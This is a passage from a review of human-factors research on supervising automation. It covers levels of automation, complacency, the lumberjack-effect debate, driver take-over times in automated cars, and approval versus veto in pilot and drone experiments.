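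The experiment supports only half of the lost-skill explanation. It shows that people who have never done a task monitor it less well, but the students began watching as soon as they had finished steering, so it doesn't show how fast an experienced operator forgets. Measuring that would take months or years, and none of the experiments in this section lasted more than about a week.

### Making decisions and watching a computer make them

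Many supervisors have no stick to feel. Their work is mostly choosing among options, and a computer can do part or all of that too. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices. They compared five arrangements:

- the person decided alone
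- the program gave advice
- the program acted if the person agreed
- the program acted unless the person objected
- the program decided everything

The third and fourth are management by consent and management by exception. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

After the automation failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions than people who had made their own decisions throughout. Intermediate levels of automation slowed decisions less. Endsley and Kiris also tested situation awareness. People under automation had perceived the basic facts as well as the others, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the journey.

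This pattern is the best evidence in this group of experiments for passive processing. People apparently took in the information without working out its meaning, as Bainbridge said operators do when they copy down instrument readings. If they had stopped looking, they would probably have known fewer of the facts. Poorer feedback is not a good explanation either, because they had the information they needed. An alarm or a better display would not obviously help someone who processes information this way.

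A later experiment complicates this account. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, separated choosing an action from carrying it out. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* describes the procedure. Thirty university students saw coloured boxes of different sizes moving at different speeds toward the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for boxes that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

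The researchers defined ten levels of automation by who monitored the screen, proposed strategies, chose one and carried it out. In some ten-minute trials, the automation stopped three times and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In others, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked questions to test the student's situation awareness. The table describes four of the levels.

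| Level | Who proposes strategies | Who chooses | Who carries out the choice | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Student | Student | Student | Most boxes reached the centre |
| Action support | Student | Student | Both | Many boxes dealt with, better recovery |
| Batch processing | Student | Student | Computer | Many boxes dealt with, poorer recovery |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few boxes reached the centre, better understanding, poorer recovery |

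Action support and batch processing differ only in who carries out the choice. With action support, students dealt with the boxes one at a time, while with batch processing they lined up several boxes and the computer worked through the list. Both increased output while the automation was running, but when it stopped, the students who had used batch processing took longer to regain control and then got less done by hand.

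Kaber and Endsley think these students were busy with future boxes and lost track of the present ones. Cummings and Mitchell saw something similar in their drone experiment, where operators neglected vehicles in trouble while they perfected the future schedule. In both cases, people were working hard on the wrong part of the task, rather than being idle or processing information passively.

Automating the choice itself, by contrast, lowered the workload and improved the students' understanding of which boxes mattered and which they had dealt with, but it hardly changed overall performance. This seems to contradict Endsley and Kiris, who found poorer understanding when a computer made the decisions. The difference may lie in how busy people were. Students facing more boxes than they could handle had little time to study the screen, and automating some of the choices gave them more. People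 planning a car journey were under less pressure, so they gained less from the help and may have relied on it instead of thinking.

Students understood the situation better under automated decision making than under most other arrangements, but still recovered poorly. Situation awareness, at least as measured, therefore can't fully explain recovery. The researchers measured it in separate trials from the failures, so a student might have understood the screen well on average and still have been thinking about the wrong box when the automation stopped. Recovery may also depend on doing part of the task by hand, however well the person understands the situation.

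These failures tested recovery rather than detection, because the students did not have to discover a subtle mistake. If the computer had instead kept choosing slightly bad strategies, the results above might be reversed, since students with time to study the screen could be the first to notice.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested the effect of leaving twelve experienced pilots a small part of an automated task in a flight simulator. The pilots always steered and watched a panel of lights and gauges themselves. Their third task was dealing with targets on the ground. Under full automation, the computer found and identified each target and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the computer still found and identified the targets, but the pilot released the weapon.

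Pilots responded faster to the panel when they controlled the weapon release than when the computer did, even though this gave them an extra task. Hancock had predicted that full automation would be more burdensome in one respect, because the pilots still had to check the computer's work and were responsible for an action they could not control. They also knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed.

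Hancock's experiment gives only limited support for approval buttons. The faster responses were to lights and gauges, not to mistakes by the targeting computer, which chose the wrong weapon only once in each automated trial. Each trial lasted six minutes and had six targets, too few for anyone to start approving by reflex.

### Attention that has gone elsewhere

People can also miss a failure because they are busy with something else and have stopped checking the machine. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this in two experiments with 40 people in total, who did four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while the automation monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

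For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

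This last result counts against the idea that people can't watch a machine for half an hour. The participants could do it when they had nothing else to do, but they neglected monitoring when two other tasks competed for their attention. A lapse in vigilance and complacency can both lead to a missed alarm, but here the problem was how people divided their attention.

It is also odd that the condition with poor detection included automation with constantly low reliability. If complacency came only from a run of successes, an obviously unreliable machine should have kept people alert. Perhaps people settle into a fixed habit of checking when a machine behaves predictably, whether well or badly, and changes in its behaviour disturb that habit.

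The missed failures may not show complacency, since somebody with three tasks has to neglect something. To tell, a researcher needs to know how often people looked at the automated task and how often they should have, and a missed failure alone doesn't establish either. The experiment does show that people are worse at detecting failures in this arrangement, which is what an engineer needs to know, even if nobody behaved unreasonably.

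*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested the effect of temporarily returning an automated task to people. Participants again steered and managed fuel, this time for three half-hour sessions, while the engine task was automated. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. Control groups left the task automated throughout.

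During the first 40 minutes with automation, all the groups detected few of its failures. Two groups then returned to manual control for ten minutes. After the automation took over the engines again, both groups detected significantly more failures than before, so the improvement outlasted the manual work.

The experiment doesn't show why this helped. Ten minutes of handling engine faults may have reminded people what a fault looks like, as steering did for Kessel and Wickens's students. The change may instead have broken a habit of not checking, or made the engine task seem important again. If the practice helped, people need to handle real or simulated faults, but if a break in routine is enough, almost any interruption might work.

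Research on vigilance studies a simpler situation, in which people wait for a rare signal. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. Researchers have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in people watching for cyber intrusions, operating partly automated trains and controlling industrial processes. People also miss rare signals when they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people search cluttered pictures for target objects, much as airport staff examine luggage. People missed about 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when only one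 picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything give up the search sooner, so making an automated system more reliable can make its remaining failures harder to find.

### The lumberjack effect

Each of these experiments used its own task, and small groups of students can produce misleading results. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) therefore pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, however, performance and situation awareness were both worse at higher degrees of automation.

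Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In the pooled results, the harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. An operator whose machine only sorts radar tracks still has to work out what to do about them, but has less reason to do so if the machine also recommends a target. This pattern fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation fairly well, but is hard to reconcile with the later box experiment, where automating the choice improved understanding.

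Despite this effect, designers can still reduce total errors by using more automation if it rarely fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a higher degree of automation reduces routine errors from 10 to 4 in every 1,000 tasks, but raises the share of automation failures that people mishandle from 20 to 50 percent. If the automation fails f times in 1,000 tasks, the extra automation prevents 6 routine errors but adds 0.3 × f mishandled failures. Total errors therefore fall if f is less than 20.

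This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a mishandled failure is 100 times as harmful as a routine error, the extra automation is worthwhile only if it fails less than once in 5,000 tasks. The argument for keeping people involved depends on how often the automation fails, how bad its failures are, and how much people's performance declines.

### Does the effect appear in real control rooms?

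Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that engineers can learn much from the lumberjack effect about places such as nuclear power stations. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes four studies on what they call their road to disillusionment. Their work draws on simulator studies going back to 1997 at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway.

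In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the predicted trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. Expert operators carried out realistic control tasks with different degrees of automation in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant behind it. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the trade-off, and they argue that the evidence for it in complex work is weak.

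Experts might differ from students because a control-room crew has years of training, written procedures and colleagues who can notice what one person misses. The crew also knows the plant well enough to recognise trouble from several signs. A student who has practised a screen task for an hour has none of this, so losing track of what the screen shows may harm the student's performance more.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the simulator study could not support such a strong conclusion. They object to the kind of automation Jamieson and Skraaning chose and to how they measured situation awareness. They also say the study had no proper measure of routine performance, so it could hardly test a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails.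 The operators' own ratings gave some support to the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning made too little of this.

Their objection about statistical power is probably the most important for interpreting the missing effect. If more automation doubled the share of mishandled failures from 20 to 40 percent, researchers would need about 80 independent failures at each degree of automation to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. They would need fewer if they compared the same crews under both conditions or used a finer measure than success or failure. Even so, professional crews and full simulators are scarce, so a study that uses them can easily miss an effect large enough to matter.

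In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning accuse their critics of misrepresenting the study in one respect, answer the objections one by one and keep their sceptical conclusion. The disagreement is partly about what kind of evidence should guide design. In a response to the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning say they prefer to build knowledge from prototypes and experiments in complex work settings, rather than mainly from models "of questionable predictive value". Wickens and colleagues start from a general pattern and want strong evidence before making an exception for nuclear operators.

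Evidence from railway signalling, another complex setting, gives the sceptics some support. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, compared levels of automation and found that workload fell as automation increased, during disruption as well as in normal running. Performance varied least between people at the highest level. But the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops working or gets something wrong. If a train breaks down and the signalling computer keeps working, the computer may be a great help.

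In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson asked what should count as an automation failure. They examined several airline accidents and argued that failures in real work are more complex than those in most experiments. This is a fair criticism of the box experiment, where the automation simply stopped for a minute. In an aircraft, a faulty sensor can feed false data to automation that is otherwise working as designed, and there may be no single moment when the crew could say the automation failed.

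Other researchers published responses. One argued that methodological limitations and conceptual errors in the simulator study left its criticism of the lumberjack effect unsupported, and that well-documented accidents already show people losing track of automated systems. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson listed points of agreement and remaining differences. This exchange was mainly about definitions and earlier evidence.

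Onnasch and colleagues have shown that the trade-off is common in controlled experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that it did not appear under one set of realistic conditions. They have not shown that expert crews are immune to it, but engineers can't assume that it will be the same size everywhere, or that it will be detectable among the other influences on a trained crew.

A better test would use expert crews and automation that chooses actions, and it would measure routine work and responses to failure separately. It would also need many failures to give a clear answer. Buying more simulator time can't fully solve this problem, because a crew that faces a failure every half hour soon expects the next one and checks the automation more carefully, while the supervisors the experiment is meant to represent may go months without seeing one. Researchers can keep failures rare by giving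 each crew only one, but then they need a great many crews.

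## Driving studies of how long people take to regain control

Drivers are much easier to recruit than nuclear operators, and their interventions are easy to time. An automated car steers and controls its speed until it meets something it can't handle, such as a closed lane or missing road markings. It then gives a warning, known as a take-over request. The take-over time runs from this request until the driver first steers or brakes. The time budget is the time from the request until the car would hit the obstacle or reach some other limit of its automation.

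Driving has produced more data on intervention times than any other kind of supervision, because carmakers have to decide how early a car should warn its driver. The largest meta-analysis of take-over times covers 129 studies, whereas Onnasch and colleagues had 18 experiments to pool when they studied the lumberjack effect.

The drivers in these studies are on the loop at best. They have to watch the road the whole time with partial automation (Level 2 on the car industry's scale), but with conditional automation (Level 3) they may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over.

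### What 129 studies found

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average take-over times from 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of this range reflects differences between the tasks. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. In another experiment, drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds when all they had to do was brake at the appearance of a red stop sign.

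Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. These comparisons give the best evidence about causes, but each used only 4 to 17 studies. Second, they correlated 18 features of the experiments with the average times across all the studies. This used far more data, but the features tend to occur together. For example, studies with more realistic simulators tended to have older participants, because universities test students on cheaper equipment. Third, they fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of comparison and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant.

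The table compares the first and third methods. The model's figures are changes from 2.15 seconds, the time for a typical case in which a driver with free hands is looking at a screen when a sound warns of an urgent problem on an empty road.

| Change in the situation | Average effect within experiments | Effect in the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| More time, or less urgency | 1.35 s slower | 1.28 s slower |
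| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower | 0.56 s slower |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | 0.29 s slower | 0.20 s slower |
| Warning by sound instead of by sight alone | 1.41 s faster | 0.51 s faster |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower | 0.43 s slower |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | Not in the model |
| Any request instead of none | 0.58 s faster | Not in the model |

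The within-experiment figures for sound and traffic come from five or fewer studies each, so their exact size is uncertain. Vibration helped about as much as sound, probably because drivers looking at a screen can feel or hear a warning they would not see.

Holding a phone lengthens take-over time largely because the driver has to move their hands back to the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this movement took longer than perceiving and processing the request to take over. Tasks that were mentally demanding but left the eyes and hands free had no clear effect on take-over time. Age had no clear effect either, even in experiments that compared drivers in their twenties with drivers around 70.

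The figure of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for a driver who has never had a takeover request before. Drivers were a second faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition, so many of the averages include people who had just practised.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A car that gives the average driver enough time to take over may still crash with many slower drivers at the wheel. Take-over times have a long tail, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking far longer. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of take-over times rose together, with a correlation of 0.82 across 397 conditions, so anything that slows drivers on average also tends to make their times more variable.

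Suppose that drivers have seven seconds to regain control, that the times they take follow a log-normal distribution (a common choice for data with a long tail) and that the standard deviation is half the mean. With a mean of three seconds, about 2 percent of drivers respond too late. With a mean of four seconds, about 8 percent do, four times as many. Much of the increase comes from the wider spread. If the standard deviation had stayed at 1.5 seconds, only about 4 percent would be late.

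The correlation is still a poor guide to the rarest cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme delays, such as when a driver has fallen asleep, and say that their analysis can't establish what time budget is safe. The published averages also leave out people who never responded. If 19 drivers take three seconds and the twentieth hits the obstacle without touching the controls, the average take-over time is three seconds.

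### Drivers who set their own pace

Most of these experiments put drivers in an emergency, but an automated car will more often hand over control for a routine reason, such as an approaching motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied routine handovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. In their simulator, 26 people travelled at 70 miles per hour, and every 30 to 45 seconds a recorded voice told them to take control or give it back. They could wait until they felt safe. In one drive they watched the road, and in another they read *National Geographic*.

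The median time to resume control was 4.6 seconds when drivers were only watching and 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to nearly 26 seconds. Neither distraction nor surprise can explain the longest time, because that driver had no magazine and each drive included about a dozen requests to take control. The driver may have been waiting for a comfortable moment.

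These figures measure how long people chose to take, and many of the drivers could surely have acted sooner. Eriksson and Stanton think designers should plan for the whole range anyway. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that a lead time of seven seconds, taken from research on emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly during a routine handover. Such manoeuvres would be acceptable to avoid a crash, but they needlessly endanger other road users when the car is only leaving the motorway.

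Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes a similar test with 12 drivers in a Tesla on two English motorways. Their median response time was 3.1 seconds, about a second and a half faster than in the simulator, although one response took 15.4 seconds. Much of the gap may be due to the different controls rather than to an effect of the simulator itself, such as the lack of danger. Drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a tablet in the centre console, while those in the Tesla could brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel.

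### First action and regained control

Under a common rule, timing ends when the driver first turns the steering wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way down. Neither threshold can distinguish a considered manoeuvre from a startled jerk, so timing can end while the driver still has no idea what is happening.

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. They tracked the drivers' eyes, steering and lane position during the minute after the automation switched off. In one drive, it switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

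For about ten seconds the drivers made few steering corrections. They then made a burst of corrections, and their steering settled only 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. After regular handovers the drivers kept their eyes fairly steadily on the road, but after handovers triggered by their looking away, their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds.

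Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect the handover. But their experiment can't fully separate the effect of expectation from that of attention, because the irregular handovers happened only to people who were already looking away from the road. By the third switch-off, around half the drivers had learned to keep the automation running by facing the road.

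In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a more recent simulator study, the variability of drivers' steering levelled off about eight seconds after the take-over, rather than forty. Their skin conductance, a sign of stress or arousal, was still changing when measurements ended a few seconds later, so a driver may steer steadily before calming down. The difference in times may be partly because these drivers received take-over requests, whereas the automation in Merat's experiment switched off without advance notice.

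A fast first action can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Sekadakis, in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, compared a basic car display with one that combined sights, sounds and vibration and adapted to the driver. With the second display, drivers noticed the take-over request sooner but took longer to complete the take-over. They were also less distracted and had fewer close encounters with other vehicles, so judging the displays by take-over time alone would have made the safer one look worse.

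A slower take-over does not guarantee better driving either. When Sekadakis grouped drivers by their behaviour after the take-over, the quickest group also made fairly smooth adjustments. A group with intermediate take-over times drove most erratically, with abrupt changes in braking. Engineers therefore have to measure how a person drives after the take-over to know whether they have regained control.

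### Why people with more time take longer

The table of effects shows that drivers who have more time respond more slowly. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with 30 seconds can check the mirrors, put down a book and adjust the seat before touching the wheel, while one with four seconds has to skip most of this. The same driver's take-over time can therefore vary widely without any change in ability.

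Part of the effect may come from how researchers record failures. A driver who needs six seconds will appear in the results if the budget is seven seconds, but may crash and be left out if it is five. With the invented distribution above and a true mean of three seconds, leaving out these drivers would lower the average to about 2.9 seconds with the longer budget and 2.7 with the shorter one. The differences in real experiments are often larger, so missing drivers probably don't explain the whole effect.

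*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on take-over times and time budgets. Its examples include six experiments that reported an average take-over time for more than one budget. The table gives the shortest and longest budgets in each.

| Year of publication | Shortest budget | Average take-over time | Longest budget | Average take-over time |
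|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5 s | 2.10 s | 7 s | 2.89 s |
| 2017 | 4.5 s | 2.07 s | 7.5 s | 1.91 s |
| 2021 | 4 s | 2.28 s | 8 s | 2.80 s |
| 2022 | 4 s | 1.75 s | 7 s | 1.79 s |
| 2023 | 5 s | 2.05 s | 10 s | 2.60 s |
| 2024 | 3 s | 2.07 s | 15 s | 3.08 s |

In the 2024 experiment, drivers with 12 more seconds of warning took their first action only one second later, so the average driver's remaining time rose from about one second to almost 12. A longer warning is therefore useful even though people respond to it more slowly.

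Sekadakis and Yannis pooled 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time* and found the same pattern. According to the equation in Sekadakis's dissertation, each extra second of time budget adds 0.11 seconds to the average take-over time. A driver given five more seconds would, on average, take about half a second longer to take over and have about four and a half seconds more to spare.

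The Athens analysis contradicts Zhang and colleagues on two other points. In its equation, urgent take-overs are 2.3 seconds slower than others and heavier traffic makes drivers faster, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in both cases. The two analyses may define urgency differently. Zhang and colleagues based it partly on the available time, while the Athens equation includes the time budget as a separate factor, so its urgency figure may partly reflect how difficult emergencies are. Sekadakis also criticises studies for defining their measures inconsistently and often not reporting the spread of their results, which makes any pooled estimate less reliable. The effect of the time budget is safer to rely on because both groups found it.

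Liang and colleagues propose that cars should set the time budget separately for each take-over. The car would predict how long this driver needs in this situation and then add a margin, which they call the take-over buffer:

time budget = predicted take-over time + take-over buffer

A 2025 preprint of the review predicted that the buffer would be a small positive number. By 2026 the review put the average buffer at 6.0 seconds, calculated from the budgets that earlier researchers recommended. That is more than twice the average take-over time of 2.65 seconds. The larger figure makes sense if drivers need time to steer around the obstacle as well as to touch the wheel.

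It is still a rough guide. In 8 of the 11 experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tested, or a longer one. If they had tested longer budgets, they might have recommended those instead.

Warning drivers too early may also make results worse. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm or find the wait annoying. They have not fitted this curve to data. The evidence for the improvement is better than the evidence for the decline, since few experiments have tested budgets much longer than 15 seconds. One study that tested budgets of up to 60 seconds recommended 10 seconds.

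The range of a car's sensors often limits how much warning the driver gets. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car must detect an obstacle 333 metres ahead to give ten seconds' notice. If it can detect obstacles only 150 metres ahead, the driver gets at most four and a half seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend prioritising longer-range sensors, or messages from other vehicles, over new kinds of alarm. For motorway exits and known roadworks, the car can use a map to warn the driver minutes in advance.

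### Failures without a warning

All these time budgets apply only when the car detects that it needs help. If it has misread the lane markings and is drifting towards a barrier, its measurements may show nothing wrong. It then issues no takeover request, and the driver has to notice the problem by watching.

Take-over experiments contain little evidence about drivers who get no request to take over. Only 34 of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis came from conditions without a request. Drivers in those conditions responded slightly faster, in 2.40 seconds on average compared with 2.75 for the rest. This is probably because most of these studies used partial automation, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road anyway. But when researchers compared drivers with and without a request in the same experiment, those with a request responded 0.58 seconds faster.

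Adding 0.58 seconds to the usual take-over time does not give a reliable estimate for silent failures. Even when drivers got no request, the researchers timed them from a definite event, such as an obstacle appearing in the lane, which a driver watching the road can see. A slow drift or a wrong reading on a display is much easier to miss, and a driver who is looking elsewhere, as the operator was before the fatal Uber crash of 2018, may miss even an obvious hazard.

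Failing to notice problems was also the main cause of delay for Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators. An average take-over time can't include people who don't respond at all.

Volunteers in driving studies also have advantages over ordinary drivers. They are usually awake and sober, and they know they are in an experiment (Martens and Zhang, 2020, *Transition from automated to manual driving*). Professional test drivers are even better prepared. Google reported in 2015 that its test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to 272 failures of its prototype cars on public roads. An owner whose car has driven faultlessly for two years has much less reason to be ready. In a silent failure, the 2.72 seconds covers only the time after the driver notices the problem, and by then the time budget may already have run out.

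## Experiments on approval and veto under time pressure

People who approve or veto a machine's proposals have an advantage over a driver whose automation fails without warning, because the machine shows them what it is about to do. They still have to judge whether the proposal is right, and experiments have found that pilots, drone operators and students often fail to reject bad ones.

People approve actions by mistake for different reasons. A programmer might wrongly let an agent delete the folder "old-backups" because there was no time to open it, because the prompt showed only its name, or because the agent is usually right and the programmer didn't bother with an easy check. Extra time would help in the first case and a list of the folder's contents in the second, but neither would do much for a programmer who trusts the agent too much.

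### Pilots who accepted faulty plans

Air traffic controllers give clearances to airliner crews, which are permissions to fly a certain route at certain heights and speeds. The aircraft's automation turns a clearance into a plan for the pilot to approve. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well pilots judge such plans. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to a series of clearances, under varying time pressure and with different display designs.

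Every descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance itself combined incompatible goals. For example, a clearance might call for a faster descent than the required speed allowed. In others, the clearance made sense but the automation implemented it inappropriately.

Olson and Sarter found that the pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. The pilots were particularly poor at detecting conflicts caused by how the automation implemented the clearance.

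Lack of time is therefore part of the explanation, but lack of information probably matters too. A pilot can notice incompatible goals by reading the clearance carefully, but to notice a faulty implementation, the pilot has to know what the automation will do and compare that with what the controller wanted. This is hard if the display doesn't show the automation's planned actions clearly, however long the pilot looks at it. In *Identifying and Mitigating Risks*, a review of cockpit automation, Olson partly blames machines' limited ability to coordinate with their crews.

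The participants were airline pilots in a familiar type of aircraft, so the problem isn't confined to students who have just learned a task. The experiment shows that approval can fail. It doesn't show that a veto would work better, because it didn't test one, and a veto would also fail if the pilot didn't notice the conflict.

### Approval against veto

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in an experiment where participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones. They also varied the accuracy of the computer's advice. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that management by consent produced the best performance and the highest situation awareness, although operators did not always rate their workload as lower. Under manual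 control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones increased.

The accuracy of the advice affected operators' trust. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) report in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that when automation was less reliable, trust declined as operators supervised more drones but improved when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

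In 2004 Ruff and colleagues again compared management by consent with management by exception, using two or four drones, and this time found no significant difference in performance or workload. They suspected this was because the operators weren't using the veto as intended. When the computer announced an action, operators tended to carry it out themselves before the computer could, which in effect turned management by exception back into management by consent.

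A follow-up experiment kept the number of drones at four and varied the length of the veto window. Consent and exception still produced similar performance, but shorter windows increased workload and worsened performance. Of these experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence that the length of a veto window matters in itself.

It is less clear why the operators acted early. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that they may not have been evaluating the computer's recommendations properly, or may not have trusted them. An operator who distrusts the computer might check its proposal and then prefer to do the job by hand, while one who isn't evaluating the proposal might press the button just to clear the message. Researchers could test which explanation is right by including some wrong proposals and seeing whether operators carry those out early as well.

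Cummings, Bruni and colleagues count both the 2002 and 2004 experiments in favour of consent. This seems too generous, since two other papers from the same laboratory report that the 2004 experiment found no difference. Reynolds's master's thesis, *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (2009), compared consent with exception in a drone simulator, using pilots, air traffic controllers and people from human factors. It also found no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness. One result therefore favours consent, and several do not show a difference.

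### Thirty seconds to stop a weapon

The four-drone experiment in which twelve people used different versions of the planning software also recorded mistaken strikes, a more serious problem than waiting time. Messages in a chat window occasionally removed a target from the strike plan, and an operator who missed or forgot the message could destroy that target by mistake. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that operators destroyed seven wrong targets in the busier scenario and one in the quieter one. Each operator nominally had three opportunities to make this mistake in the busier scenario and two in the quieter one, which gives error rates of about 19 and 4 percent, but the real number of opportunities varied with where each operator sent the drones.

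In the version with the 30-second veto, separate boxes announced the arming and the firing of each weapon, so the operator could object twice. Thirty seconds is double what Patriot crews had, and should be enough to read a box and click on it. But the box announced only the coming action. To know that the action was wrong, the operator had to connect it with an earlier message in another window.

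Operators with the veto destroyed more wrong targets than those using two of the other versions. They also did best on questions about the current situation, probably because they had fewer buttons to press and more time to watch. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that these operators were complacent and may have shown automation bias, because they did not check the updated plan before letting the computer fire.

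The evidence for this is weak. With so few people using each version, the differences in the number of wrong targets destroyed were not statistically significant. The operators who armed and fired every weapon by hand also destroyed more wrong targets than the two middle groups, and they can't have been relying on the computer to fire. Forgetting the cancellation message would explain the mistakes of both groups. If that is what happened, the obvious remedy is to show the cancellation in the veto box, or to have it block the weapon automatically.

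Mitchell and colleagues found that the version with the veto was faster, with the lowest total time in which any drone needed attention. However, it did not clearly improve results. In the busy scenario, operators with the veto scored significantly higher than those whose software suggested schedule changes, but not significantly higher than those who did everything by hand.

Cummings and Mitchell describe the version with suggestions, which had the worst scores, as the closest to management by consent. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues later cite the experiment as evidence that performance can fall dramatically under management by consent. But the computer suggested changes to the timetable, such as moving the time of a strike, and the operators still armed and fired the weapons themselves. No version had the computer ask for approval to fire, so the experiment can't show whether approval would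 have prevented more mistakes than the veto did.

### When the recommendation is wrong

An experiment on redirecting missiles gives somewhat better evidence of misplaced trust. The US Navy was designing a new Tomahawk missile that an operator could redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, gave 64 engineering students a table on paper with missiles down the side and targets across the top. When a new target appeared, the student had to choose which missile to redirect. The students had about an hour and a half of training, and six others had failed a qualifying quiz.

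Each student made one choice with a recommendation and one without. The recommendation was a set of circles beside the possible missiles, shaded from white for a poor match to black for the best. Half of the students also had intelligence information that the computer's formula did not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

Students decided significantly faster with the computer's recommendation but were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024), but took no longer to decide. Students who noticed that the recommendation conflicted with the intelligence would presumably have hesitated, so many probably did not compare the two. Since they had the information they needed, this suggests misplaced trust in the computer.

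Another possible explanation is that the wrong recommendations made the students' problem harder by giving them an extra piece of information to consider. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect. They cite a cleaner comparison by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that an aid display the state of the aircraft and leave the decision to the pilot, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

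Cummings and Guerlain took a similar approach in their next prototype, in which the computer would work out which missiles could reach the target in time but would not rank them. This removes the recommendation that people might follow too readily, but it also makes decisions slower.

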